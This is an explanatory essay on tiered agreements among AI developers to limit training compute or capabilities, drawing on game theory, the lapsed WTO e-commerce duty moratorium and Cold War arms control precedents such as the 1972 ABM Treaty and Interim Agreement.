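# Tiered commitments among AI developers to restrain compute or capabilities

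## What a tiered commitment is and what problem it is meant to solve

A tiered commitment is an agreement whose parties accept obligations that differ in strictness or duration. In the version for AI, a small group of the companies that build the most capable systems would accept an indefinite limit on their work, and a larger group would accept the same limit temporarily. Neither promise would bind anyone until enough companies had joined. Trade and arms control agreements contain pieces of this arrangement, but no known agreement among AI developers had this form by early December 2026.

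A tiered commitment is meant to address the problem of competition. A developer may think the whole industry should slow down but refuse to do so alone, because it would lose ground to rivals that kept going. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 public statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

### Two developers and a table

This situation is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, and news coverage such as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to AI companies. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) wrote out the game as they think supporters of racing see it. They were thinking more of states than companies, but the table applies equally well to two developers, A and B. The numbers only rank the outcomes, with 4 as the best.

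| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't accept this table themselves. They cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely for everyone, including the winner. They also cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate rivals, who could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. With these payoffs, A gains nothing by racing if B slows, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

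That is right, but only barely, because racing still never has a lower payoff than slowing in the revised table (3 against 3 if B slows, 1 against 0 if B races). A developer with the slightest doubt about its rival would therefore still race. If the value of racing alone were slightly below 3, each developer would prefer to slow if the other slowed, and would race only if it expected the other to race. Game theorists call this a trust game or assurance game.

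In a trust game, developers would slow down if they were confident the others would too, and a rule that nobody has to slow until enough have joined provides much of that confidence. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each developer still gains by cheating after everyone has signed, so the agreement also needs inspection and some penalty.

Nobody has measured the payoffs that would determine whether AI developers race or restrain themselves, and the theoretical work gives different answers for different levels of risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, both firms run a risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good, and the risk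 grows with the gap. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, mutual restraint is stable and racing is not. In between, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. An agreement would be most useful in this middle range. In the model, restraint is also harder to sustain the longer a firm can keep new capabilities hidden inside the company, since it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

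*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion for two states. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. The states face a trust game when both fear catastrophe enough relative to the prize for winning. When they are nearly level and fear catastrophe less, the only stable outcome is a race, even if both expect it to end badly. This isn't encouraging for leading AI companies that are nearly level with each other.

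Some developers may face no dilemma at all. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each player gets 1 per round if both develop safely and 2 if both develop unsafely. With these numbers, both players are better off developing safely only if the risk that builds up over many unsafe rounds exceeds about 13%. A developer that thinks its own risk is lower than that prefers the race, so assurances about its rivals won't persuade it to join a commitment.

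### The design in its simplest form

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training sets a model's internal numbers (its weights) from data, which takes an enormous amount of calculation. Compute is the processing used to train or run AI models. Engineers measure the compute used in training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations performed, not the number per second. For example, 10,000 hypothetical chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days.

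Suppose, as another invented example, that the world has six frontier developers. Two of them promise, with no end date, not to train any model with more than a stated amount of compute. These two are the core group, and their promise is the permanent restraint. The other four are willing to stay below the same amount for only two years. Those that sign up form the wider group, and their promise is a temporary standstill.

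The agreement also contains an entry-into-force threshold, which is the number, combined share or named list of parties that must accept it before it binds anyone. If the threshold is five of the six developers and only four sign, none of them is bound. When a fifth signs, all five must keep to the limit. The sixth is a hold-out, which can carry on as before and may benefit from the others' restraint. Two years later the standstill expires. The wider group can then exceed the limit unless its members agree to renew, but the core group is still bound by it.

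"Permanent" here means that the limit has no end date. The agreement can still let a core developer leave after giving notice, or if a stated emergency arises. The standstill lapses if nobody acts, so a developer in the wider group that wants out only has to wait. The permanent restraint continues by default, so a core developer that wants out has to announce its withdrawal and defend it.

### Four different things called tiers

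The word "tier" causes some trouble here, since people use it for at least four kinds of difference.

Tiers can differ in whom they bind, with some developers having duties and others none. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a safety law of this kind, which would cover frontier companies but not smaller ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Tiers can also differ in duration, such as two years for one group and no end date for another. They can differ in what they restrict, so that one group limits the compute it uses for training while another limits how far it lets AI systems do AI research. Finally, they can restrict the same thing more strictly for some developers, for example with a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for one group and 10^27 for the other (both figures are invented).

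The simple design sorts developers into two groups whose commitments last for different lengths of time. The object of the commitment (what it restrains) and its strictness are the same for everyone. A negotiator could vary those too, but then it would be hard to tell who had given up more.

Two other arrangements resemble tiered commitments but differ from them. AI companies' own safety policies sort models into levels, such as "low" to "critical" in the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy, but those levels rank how dangerous a model is and don't specify what companies owe each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. These steps widen participation over time but don't divide members into a permanent class and a temporary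 one.

### How it differs from a pause, a pledge and an if-then commitment

A uniform pause applies the same rule to every party for the same length of time. Roussel and colleagues recount the two best-known calls for one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and over 30,000 people signed it. In October 2025 the same organisation called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. A uniform pause requires someone to choose one duration for everyone. Six months may be acceptable to reluctant companies but too short to be useful to worried ones. An open-ended ban may satisfy the worried companies but be unacceptable to the reluctant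 ones.

A unilateral pledge avoids the negotiation. Anthropic has postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company is also testing a 14-day wait before using that model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable. These are real but modest sacrifices, and Anthropic needed nobody's consent to make them. But it can also stop whenever it likes. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

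OpenAI's experience shows the other weakness. In September 2026, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and its *People must remain in control of the future* says this pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI also complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs keep to comparable standards. In the payoff table, a developer that slows alone risks a payoff of 0, and an entry-into-force threshold is meant to prevent that outcome.

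An if-then commitment is a promise to add safeguards, or to stop, when a model reaches a named capability. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment gives the general form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", with development or release delayed if the safeguards aren't ready. The primer's example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that finds this ability in its model may release the model only if even a determined user could not extract the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. If the developer cannot do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it.

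Tiered commitments are attractive because people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can sign the same text. Those who think it will arrive soon expect the safeguards to apply soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to do little more than some testing. By mid-2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed policies of this type.

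An if-then commitment takes effect when a developer's own model reaches a named capability, regardless of what its rivals are doing, whereas a tiered commitment takes effect when enough rivals have joined, regardless of what any model can do. An if-then commitment therefore requires little of a company at first, but the competitive problem returns later, when the first company to reach the named capability may have to stop while the others continue. The two can be combined, since the standstill in a tiered commitment could start to bind at a specified capability.

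The companies' proposals in late 2026 are closer to a shared if-then commitment than to a set of tiers, because they would give every frontier developer the same obligations. OpenAI wants common standards that require developers to prove their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors. The White House accord, which six technology companies have signed, resembles a tiered commitment even less, because the milestones reported in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* concern auditors, board committees and internal controls, and set no ceiling on development.

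### Why have two durations at all?

Tiers are meant to include developers who would never accept a permanent limit. If a permanent limit is the only option, a few developers will sign and the rest will keep racing. A two-year standstill on its own might attract more, but it would release everyone when it expired, including those who would have accepted a permanent limit. Offering both lets the standstill cover more developers than a permanent limit could, while those who accepted the permanent limit stay bound after the standstill ends.

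Whether a tiered commitment brings in any important developers depends on what the reluctant ones object to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might get there first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) would like him to state whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties, and presumes he would still oppose it. The question is a good one for any developer. One that objects only to stopping alone could join the core group, provided the threshold is high enough. One that objects to the lack of an end date could join the wider group. One that rejects any halt will join neither, unless the limit still allows it plenty of useful work.

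The main doubt is that the core group may fall behind when the standstill ends. Roussel and colleagues find that, under some conditions in their model, the leader prefers to pause and the weaker rival, seeing a small chance to overtake, races past it. A core developer would be promising in advance to stand still in the leader's position. If every developer expects this, they may all ask to join the wider group instead.

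## A permanent rule for some and a temporary standstill for all: the WTO ban on e-commerce duties

The closest precedent for mixing permanent and temporary restraint comes from trade. In 1998 all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions" such as downloaded films and software. They had to renew the promise about every two years, and it lapsed in March 2026. Since then, 67 members have been preparing a permanent ban on such duties among themselves, and a group of 23 that includes the United States has made a looser pledge.

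Nobody planned this arrangement as a tiered commitment, and its parts fit together less neatly than those in the invented example of six AI developers. But governments have argued over nearly all of those parts in real negotiations, and some of the problems that arose could easily recur.

### A cheap promise that any member could block

In Geneva on 20 May 1998, WTO ministers agreed only to "continue their current practice" of not charging customs duties (taxes on imports) on electronic transmissions. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), written for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, traces the history of this promise, usually called the moratorium.

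The moratorium had little legal force because ministers did not place it under any of the treaties that the WTO's dispute procedure enforces. If a member had started charging duties, the others could not have brought a case or retaliated for that alone. Lawyers call this kind of commitment soft law, meaning that breaking it has political consequences but no legal penalty.

The moratorium was also temporary. Members had to renew it by consensus, meaning that no member present formally objected, normally at the conference of ministers that the WTO holds about every two years. It lapsed after the Seattle conference in 1999 and again after the Cancún conference in 2003, because both conferences broke down over subjects unrelated to e-commerce. Ministers extended it retroactively at Doha in 2001, and the General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences, extended it again in August 2004.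 No member had used either gap to charge duties.

As trade moved online, governments that had taxed imported discs and books collected nothing when people downloaded the same films and texts. TechCentral's *WTO showdown looms over e-commerce tariff moratorium* reports two studies of the lost revenue. A 2019 research paper from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, put the potential loss to developing countries at $10 billion for 2017. A study by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, found that sales taxes on imported digital services could largely make up for the loss. That is less reassuring for governments with weak tax systems, which Jose notes many developing countries have. Some developing countries also wanted duties to protect their young digital companies from large foreign ones.

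These governments had bargaining power because the moratorium could be renewed only by consensus. Any member could block renewal, so every member had something to trade at each conference, even if it cared little about downloads. In 2022 a group that included India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal, and ministers reached agreement only in the last days of the conference. Members also linked the moratorium to the WTO's programme of talks on e-commerce, so a government could withhold its consent to one until it was satisfied with the other.

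The same conference added a sunset clause, under which the moratorium would expire by 31 March 2024 unless ministers or the General Council extended it. In 2024 ministers renewed the moratorium again, but with a stricter clause. It would expire at the next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and the text did not mention a further extension.

This changed little legally, because the moratorium had always needed renewing, but it helped the opponents politically. The lapses of 1999 and 2003 were accidents that members later repaired. After 2024, expiry was the default that all members had agreed to, and any government that wanted a different outcome had to persuade every other one.

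### Two years or nearly five

The next conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. Beforehand, the United States and a group of richer and poorer co-sponsors had proposed making the moratorium permanent. Brazil and the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group had each proposed extending it until the following conference.

Both camps softened their positions. According to Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, a report for the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the American position, the United States dropped its demand for a permanent moratorium, then asked for at least ten years, and finally came down to about four. India and South Africa, which had wanted the moratorium to expire as agreed, also gave way. Ambey (2026), in *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses*, reports that India would accept an extension to 2030 only if it was linked to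 separate talks on intellectual property. Ambey suggests that India's own interests had changed, since its exports of digitally delivered services grew by 18% in 2025 to $328 billion.

By the end, members disagreed about how long to extend the moratorium. Brazil and Türkiye offered two years, in line with past practice. The United States wanted the moratorium to run until the end of 2030, nearly five years, with a review after four. A Jamaican minister who was mediating wrote the 2030 date into a draft, which several delegates thought was one-sided. The Tribune's *WTO talks conclude; no consensus on extension of e-commerce duty moratorium* reports that the conference chair said afterwards, "we ran out of time". With no new decision, the moratorium expired under the 2024 sunset clause.

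Each of the governments in the final dispute was willing to accept at least two more years, yet they ended up with none. The Americans argued, with some justification, that businesses needed predictability. Ashish Aggarwal of Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, told Ambey that there was little reason for two-year terms and that six years would suit investment decisions better. But the length of a term also determines how soon the next negotiation comes, so short terms favor governments that win concessions at each renewal over those that have to make them.

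The General Council tried again in May. Türkiye withdrew its objection, but Brazil still opposed a four-year extension, according to The Nation Thailand's *WTO members agree e-commerce duty pact after moratorium lapses*. Brazil's objection alone kept the moratorium from returning.

### A permanent ban among 67 members and a pledge among 23

Supporters of the ban turned to plurilateral agreements, which are agreements among some members of a larger organisation that bind only those that join.

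The first is the Agreement on Electronic Commerce. Its participants finished negotiating it in 2024, and on 28 March 2026, during the Yaoundé conference, a large group of them decided to bring it into force among themselves. The official launch statement counted 66 members. The WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027* counts 67, which account for about 70% of global trade, and adds that Chile intends to join. China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom are taking part, but the United States is not.

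Most of the agreement covers matters such as electronic signatures, spam and the protection of personal data, but one article bans customs duties on transmissions between a person in one participating country and a person in another. Jose expects the parties to keep this ban permanently. As with the permanent restraint in the AI design, they could still revisit it. According to the factsheet attached to the Australian foreign ministry's launch statement, *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (DFAT, 2026), the parties may review the article after five years and consider amending it.

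The agreement takes effect only after 45 members, about two thirds of the 67, have accepted it. A government accepts by depositing a formal document, usually after its parliament or cabinet has approved the text. The agreement binds the first 45 members 30 days after the 45th deposit, and each later member 30 days after its own deposit. The threshold counts members regardless of size, whereas the threshold for the 1996 Information Technology Agreement depended on shares of trade. The ambassadors who coordinate the group call mid-2027 an "ambitious but feasible" date for reaching 45.

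The second arrangement is much simpler. On 2 April 2026, days after the moratorium lapsed, the United States and 22 other members, including Britain, Japan and Mexico, promised not to charge each other e-commerce duties (Farge, 2026, *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties*). They called the pledge "a temporary, plurilateral measure of support" and meant it to last until the General Council met in May. When that meeting failed to revive the moratorium, they issued a new version that took effect on 8 May. The Nation Thailand reported 19 members at that point, while Jose counts 23 in the revised text. Although the sponsors had presented the pledge as temporary, the new version has no stated end date, and any WTO member may join. John Denton, who heads the International Chamber of Commerce, welcomed it as a "sticking plaster" and urged governments to treat it as a bridge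 back to a moratorium for everyone.

| | The moratorium | Agreement on Electronic Commerce | The pledge of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | All WTO members (166 in 2026) | 67 members preparing to accept | 23 members |
| **How long** | Until the next conference or a set date | No end date, with a possible review after five years | No stated end date |
| **When it binds** | From 1998, with two gaps, to March 2026 | 30 days after the 45th acceptance | Since 8 May 2026 |

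The group preparing for a permanent ban is about three times as large as the group with the stopgap, which is the reverse of the AI design. Kanth notes that most of the pledge's sponsors belong to both groups. If the Yaoundé meeting had succeeded, there would have been a proper two-tier structure, with the agreement binding its parties permanently and the moratorium binding all 166 members for a few years. If the agreement enters into force in mid-2027, both tiers would have been in place for about three and a half years under the American end date, or about nine months under the Brazilian one.

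Surprisingly, the United States pressed hardest for a permanent ban but stayed out of the agreement that contains one and joined the pledge instead. Its government was still reviewing the matter in March, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, 65 other WTO members introduce first set of global digital trade*. A party can want a permanent rule and still dislike the text that contains it. An AI developer might likewise favour an indefinite limit on training but refuse to join a core group because of its inspections or governing body.

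### Who has to recognise the agreement?

The 67 would have preferred to add their agreement to the WTO's rulebook. That requires the consent of all members, including those the agreement would not bind, and India and others have blocked the addition twice. insider.gr's *Μέλη του οργανισμού συμφώνησαν σε παγκόσμιο πλαίσιο κανόνων για το ψηφιακό εμπόριο* quotes a senior European diplomat who called the decision to go ahead anyway a strong message to members that use consensus to block progress.

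The group still asked the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, to act as depositary, the official who receives and counts the acceptances, and it wanted support from the WTO's staff. India asked in a letter of 9 July 2026 on what legal basis she could do this without consensus, as The Indian Express' *India & most WTO members remain at loggerheads on plurilateral pacts* reports. The General Council debated the question at length a few days later. Pakistan objected to a group using the WTO's institutions without the other members' consent, though it did not object to the substance of the agreement. Brazil and the United States joined the criticism, and the American delegation said that the agreement "is not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Okonjo-Iweala replied that international law allowed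 her to certify the agreement and WTO rules did not forbid it, but she also urged the participants to settle their position with the other members.

They had not succeeded by October. The group's coordinators circulated written answers to India on 24 September. At the General Council meeting on 5 and 6 October, the United States argued that the Director-General had no authority to act as depositary while members were blocking the agreement's addition to WTO rules, and the European Union disagreed, as Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports.

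That meeting also ended without a decision on the lapsed moratorium, according to McLoone (2026). Shortly before the meeting, the Third World Network reported confusion over whether the United States might now accept two years, the term Brazil had offered in March. The pledge therefore remained in place among its members, and the agreement had still not received the 45 acceptances it needed. Some of these will take time. Switzerland, for example, opened a public consultation on the agreement only on 14 October, and Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*, gives its closing date as 28 January 2027.

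A group of AI developers would face a version of this legal quarrel. Somebody would have to record who has joined, announce that the group has reached its threshold, and hear complaints. If the group gives these jobs to a body that hold-outs also belong to, the hold-outs can obstruct an agreement they never signed. A new body would avoid that, but the group would have to pay for it and persuade outsiders to take it seriously.

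### Why the trade promise was easier to keep

No WTO member charged customs duties on electronic transmissions in the 28 years of the moratorium, but this is weak evidence that promises without penalties work. Jose thinks the moratorium deterred members somewhat and that practical difficulties probably mattered more. A customs office would have to decide when a download counts as an import, where it came from and what it is worth, even though downloads don't pass through a checkpoint. Indonesia went furthest, creating a tariff category for software and other digital goods in 2018, but it set the rate at zero. Even after the moratorium lapsed, Ambey found little sign of governments rushing to charge duties.

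AI developers are in a different position because they already know how to train larger models and expect to make money from them. A promise to give up their main product is much harder to keep than a promise not to do something difficult and of doubtful value.

The payoff from cheating (racing alone, in the previous section's table) is also low in digital trade and may be very high in AI. A government that taxes downloads raises costs for its own consumers and companies, and some of the economic modelling that Jose cites finds that this harm would probably outweigh the revenue. The tax wouldn't put the government permanently ahead of its neighbours, whereas a developer that trains past a shared limit might gain a lead that its rivals can't close.

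Duties are also visible, because a government can't collect one without telling importers to pay it. A developer, by contrast, can train a model in its own data centres for months without telling anyone, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain.

A government can abolish a duty and refund the money, so the retroactive extension at Doha could have repaired the damage even if some members had charged duties in the meantime. A lapse in an AI standstill could not be repaired in this way. If one developer used a six-month gap to train a much more capable model, a later extension would not remove the model, and the other developers would want to catch up before agreeing to stop again. An AI agreement would need to settle what follows the standstill well before it expires, or keep the limit in force while the parties negotiate.

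Parties to the Agreement on Electronic Commerce owe duty-free treatment only to one another, which gives countries outside it some reason to join. AI developers can't limit the benefits of their restraint to members, because any added safety reaches hold-outs too. A tiered commitment for AI would have to offer members something else that outsiders don't get.

### Problems that AI developers would share

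The dispute over length carries over to AI developers, and it would probably be worse. Brazil and the United States failed to agree even though they differed by less than three years over a promise that cost them very little. For an AI developer, every additional year could mean lost revenue and more time for hold-outs to catch up. A permanent tier doesn't settle the dispute, because its members would care a great deal about how long everyone else stays bound.

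How the parties renew a standstill matters just as much. In the invented example with six developers, four belong to the wider group. If renewal requires all four to agree, each can demand a concession every two years, perhaps on something unrelated to safety. One alternative is to let those who are willing renew among themselves, as the 23 members did in May 2026. This removes the veto but can shrink the group drastically, in that case from 166 members to 23. The smaller group was tolerable for duties because hardly any members outside it were likely to charge them. Among AI developers, the departure of one important developer might make the rest abandon the standstill.

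Majority voting would avoid both problems, but parties may not accept it. WTO members still broadly agree on keeping decisions by consensus, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), despite years of unsuccessful talks about reforming the organisation. Governments that complain about other members' vetoes may still want to keep their own. AI companies could well want the same power over a decision that might bind them for another two years.

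The last shared problem is definition. The 1998 declaration never defined "electronic transmissions", and members came to read the term in incompatible ways. India, South Africa and Indonesia held that the moratorium covered only the signal that carries a film, for example, and left governments free to tax the film itself. Australia, Japan, the European Union and others held that it covered the content too, since the ban would otherwise be almost meaningless. A third reading, found mainly in academic writing, covered products that people once bought in physical form, such as books and music, but not digital services. Ambey writes that the status of cloud computing and AI models is also still unsettled.

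The vagueness helped at first, because governments could all sign in 1998 without agreeing on what they were signing. It became a problem when more money depended on what the term covered. The 23 members have now written the broad reading into their pledge, which covers "the content of the transmission". Jose reads the Agreement on Electronic Commerce in the same way, although Ambey reports that the agreement does not define the term's scope. A clear definition also gives governments that hold the narrow reading a reason to stay out.

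A promise not to "train" a model beyond a stated amount of compute would raise the same kind of question. Suppose a developer stops just below the limit, releases the model, and then uses the same amount of compute again to train it further. One signatory might count the two amounts together and another separately. Each could honestly believe it was keeping its word, as Indonesia did when it created its tariff category and maintained that the moratorium allowed it.

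## Permanent and time-limited limits in arms control

Weapons agreements are a harder test of restraint than the e-commerce moratorium because a government that secretly breaks one may gain a military advantage. Governments have still accepted some weapons limits with no end date and others with a fixed term. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement of each kind on the same day.

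### Two agreements from one summit

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited systems for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a group of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. In a letter submitting both texts to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) explained that the treaty had unlimited duration. Either country could still leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

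The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers (silos on land and launch tubes on submarines) for five years. Neither country could start new silos, although the Soviet Union could finish those it was already building. A protocol sets the ceilings for submarines, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces it in full.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
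|---|---|---|
| **Land-based launchers in May 1972** | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| **Submarine launchers counted at the start** | 656 | 740 |
| **Most submarine launchers allowed** | 710 | 950 |
| **Most modern missile submarines allowed** | 44 | 62 |

A country could exceed its starting number of submarine launchers only by scrapping an older launcher for each new one, so its total number of launchers could not rise. This held the United States to about 1,710 launchers and the Soviet Union to about 2,358, or 38% more.

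The United States could accept the smaller number because it gave up little under the freeze. It had no silos under construction, while the Soviet Union was still building them. It was also ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads, and the freeze limited neither advantage.

The two governments paired the agreements because a country that can shoot down most incoming missiles gives its rival a reason to build more, so that some get through. A lasting limit on defences removed that reason. But the negotiators were not ready to agree to permanent limits on offensive weapons. For example, the Americans dropped their demand for a ban on mobile land-based launchers to get an agreement. The Aerospace Corporation (2021), an American research organisation, describes the Interim Agreement as a "holding action" that gave the two sides time to negotiate a more complete one.

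Each agreement depended on the other. The Interim Agreement could enter into force only together with the ABM Treaty. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Soviet delegation that failure to reach a fuller agreement on offensive arms within five years could give the United States grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. In effect, he used the permanent limit as leverage in the talks to replace the temporary one. A core group of AI developers could do the same by reserving the right to leave if the wider group refused to negotiate a successor to the standstill.

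The American threat turned out to be weak, as the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty after five years passed without a fuller agreement. It left only in June 2002, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, after the limit with no end date had lasted almost 30 years. By then it had a different reason, which was that President George W. Bush wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran.

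Both countries accepted both the permanent and the time-limited limits, so the 1972 accords were tiered by what they limited, not by party. The AI design divides developers into a core group and a wider group, but negotiators could borrow the 1972 arrangement instead. In a hypothetical case, every developer might permanently give up letting AI systems train their successors without human approval, and also accept a two-year ceiling on training compute. No developer would then have to keep limiting its training runs while its rivals resumed larger ones, which is the main worry about joining a core group. The drawback is that every developer would have to make at least one permanent commitment, and the wider group exists for developers that won't.

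The Soviet delegation offered to observe both agreements from the day of signature, and the Americans agreed. Otherwise either country could have started new silos in the four months before the agreements entered into force on 3 October. AI developers waiting for enough signatures to bring a commitment into force could similarly rush through a large training run.

### What the freeze did not count

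The Interim Agreement let both countries modernise the missiles inside their launchers. The Department of State's letter noted that the United States could keep converting its silos to the new Minuteman III missile and its submarines to the new Poseidon missile. Both missiles carried several warheads that could each hit a different target.

Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52* gives Minuteman III's original capacity as up to three warheads. The United States eventually put the missile in 550 silos, which could then hold up to 1,650 warheads but still counted as 550 launchers. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s. During that decade, the American stock of strategic warheads roughly doubled, and the Soviet stock grew even faster.

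Both countries kept to the freeze while this happened. They had limited launchers largely because they could count them. Neither allowed the other to inspect its bases, so they relied on what treaties call national technical means, chiefly satellites, which could photograph a silo but not show how many warheads were inside the missile. The agreement therefore didn't limit the number of warheads, which was hardest to check, and the countries competed on that instead. A cap on training compute would have a similar gap, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same compute.

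The definitions also left room for growth. The parties agreed not to increase the dimensions of a silo "significantly", meaning by more than 10–15%. The Americans wanted a common definition of a "heavy" missile, because the agreement barred either country from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The Soviet delegation refused. Smith then announced that the United States would treat any missile much larger than the largest existing light one as heavy. His statement wasn't binding, and the Soviet Union later put the SS-19, a much larger missile with up to six warheads, into silos built for the light SS-11.

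### The test moratorium of 1958

Unlike the Interim Agreement, an earlier pause in nuclear testing had no written text, no fixed term and no way to check compliance. In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each announced that they would stop testing while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November, and then all three stopped for almost three years.

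They never turned these announcements into a joint agreement. At the end of 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower declared that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. The Soviet government complained that a member of the Western alliance was testing while its allies claimed to show restraint.

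The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. Dozens more tests followed that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the preparations must have begun while the moratorium still held. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test. In March 1962 President John F. Kennedy said that his country would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

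This is the worst precedent for an AI standstill because the party that broke the promise had prepared in secret, and its rivals needed time to catch up. An AI developer could likewise assemble chips, data and staff during a standstill and start a large training run the day it ended.

But negotiations continued after the collapse. They had stalled over underground tests, which instruments of the time could not always distinguish from earthquakes. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet government would allow three. The negotiators then left out underground tests, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each party could detect violations from outside the other's territory. The treaty has no end date and is still in force.

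The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which was permanent, was much narrower than the moratorium on nuclear testing it replaced. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. A treaty banning all tests was not adopted until 1996, and it has yet to enter into force.

### A freeze that outlasted its term

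The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still negotiating its successor. Each announced that it would keep observing the limits if the other did. They signed the successor, SALT II, in June 1979. The US Senate never approved it, partly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, but both governments said they would respect it too. This informal restraint lasted until 1986, when President Ronald Reagan announced that the SALT limits would no longer govern American forces.

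The expired freeze lasted longer than the test moratorium because satellites still let each country check the other's launchers, and cheating would have required digging new silos in plain view. Both countries also had a successor agreement to protect, first as a draft and then as a signed text. They gave up little by holding to the freeze, since they could keep adding warheads.

The example is only moderately encouraging for AI developers. It suggests that they could keep to a limit for some time after its legal force ended, provided they could see what the others were doing. But the two governments found their limit easy to keep, and it had not stopped their arsenals from growing.

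### How 25 years became indefinite

Among these cases, only the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) went from a fixed term to an indefinite one through a procedure in its own text. It also divides its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency, a body linked to the UN, inspect their civilian nuclear material.

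In exchange, the nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and the treaty protects every party's right to peaceful nuclear technology. Countries without the bomb also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build one. These different duties make the NPT a commitment tiered by party, although its duration was the same for everyone. The treaty puts its strictest limit on countries that didn't have the weapon, whereas the AI design would put it on some of the leading developers. That is harder to ask because the leaders have more to give up.

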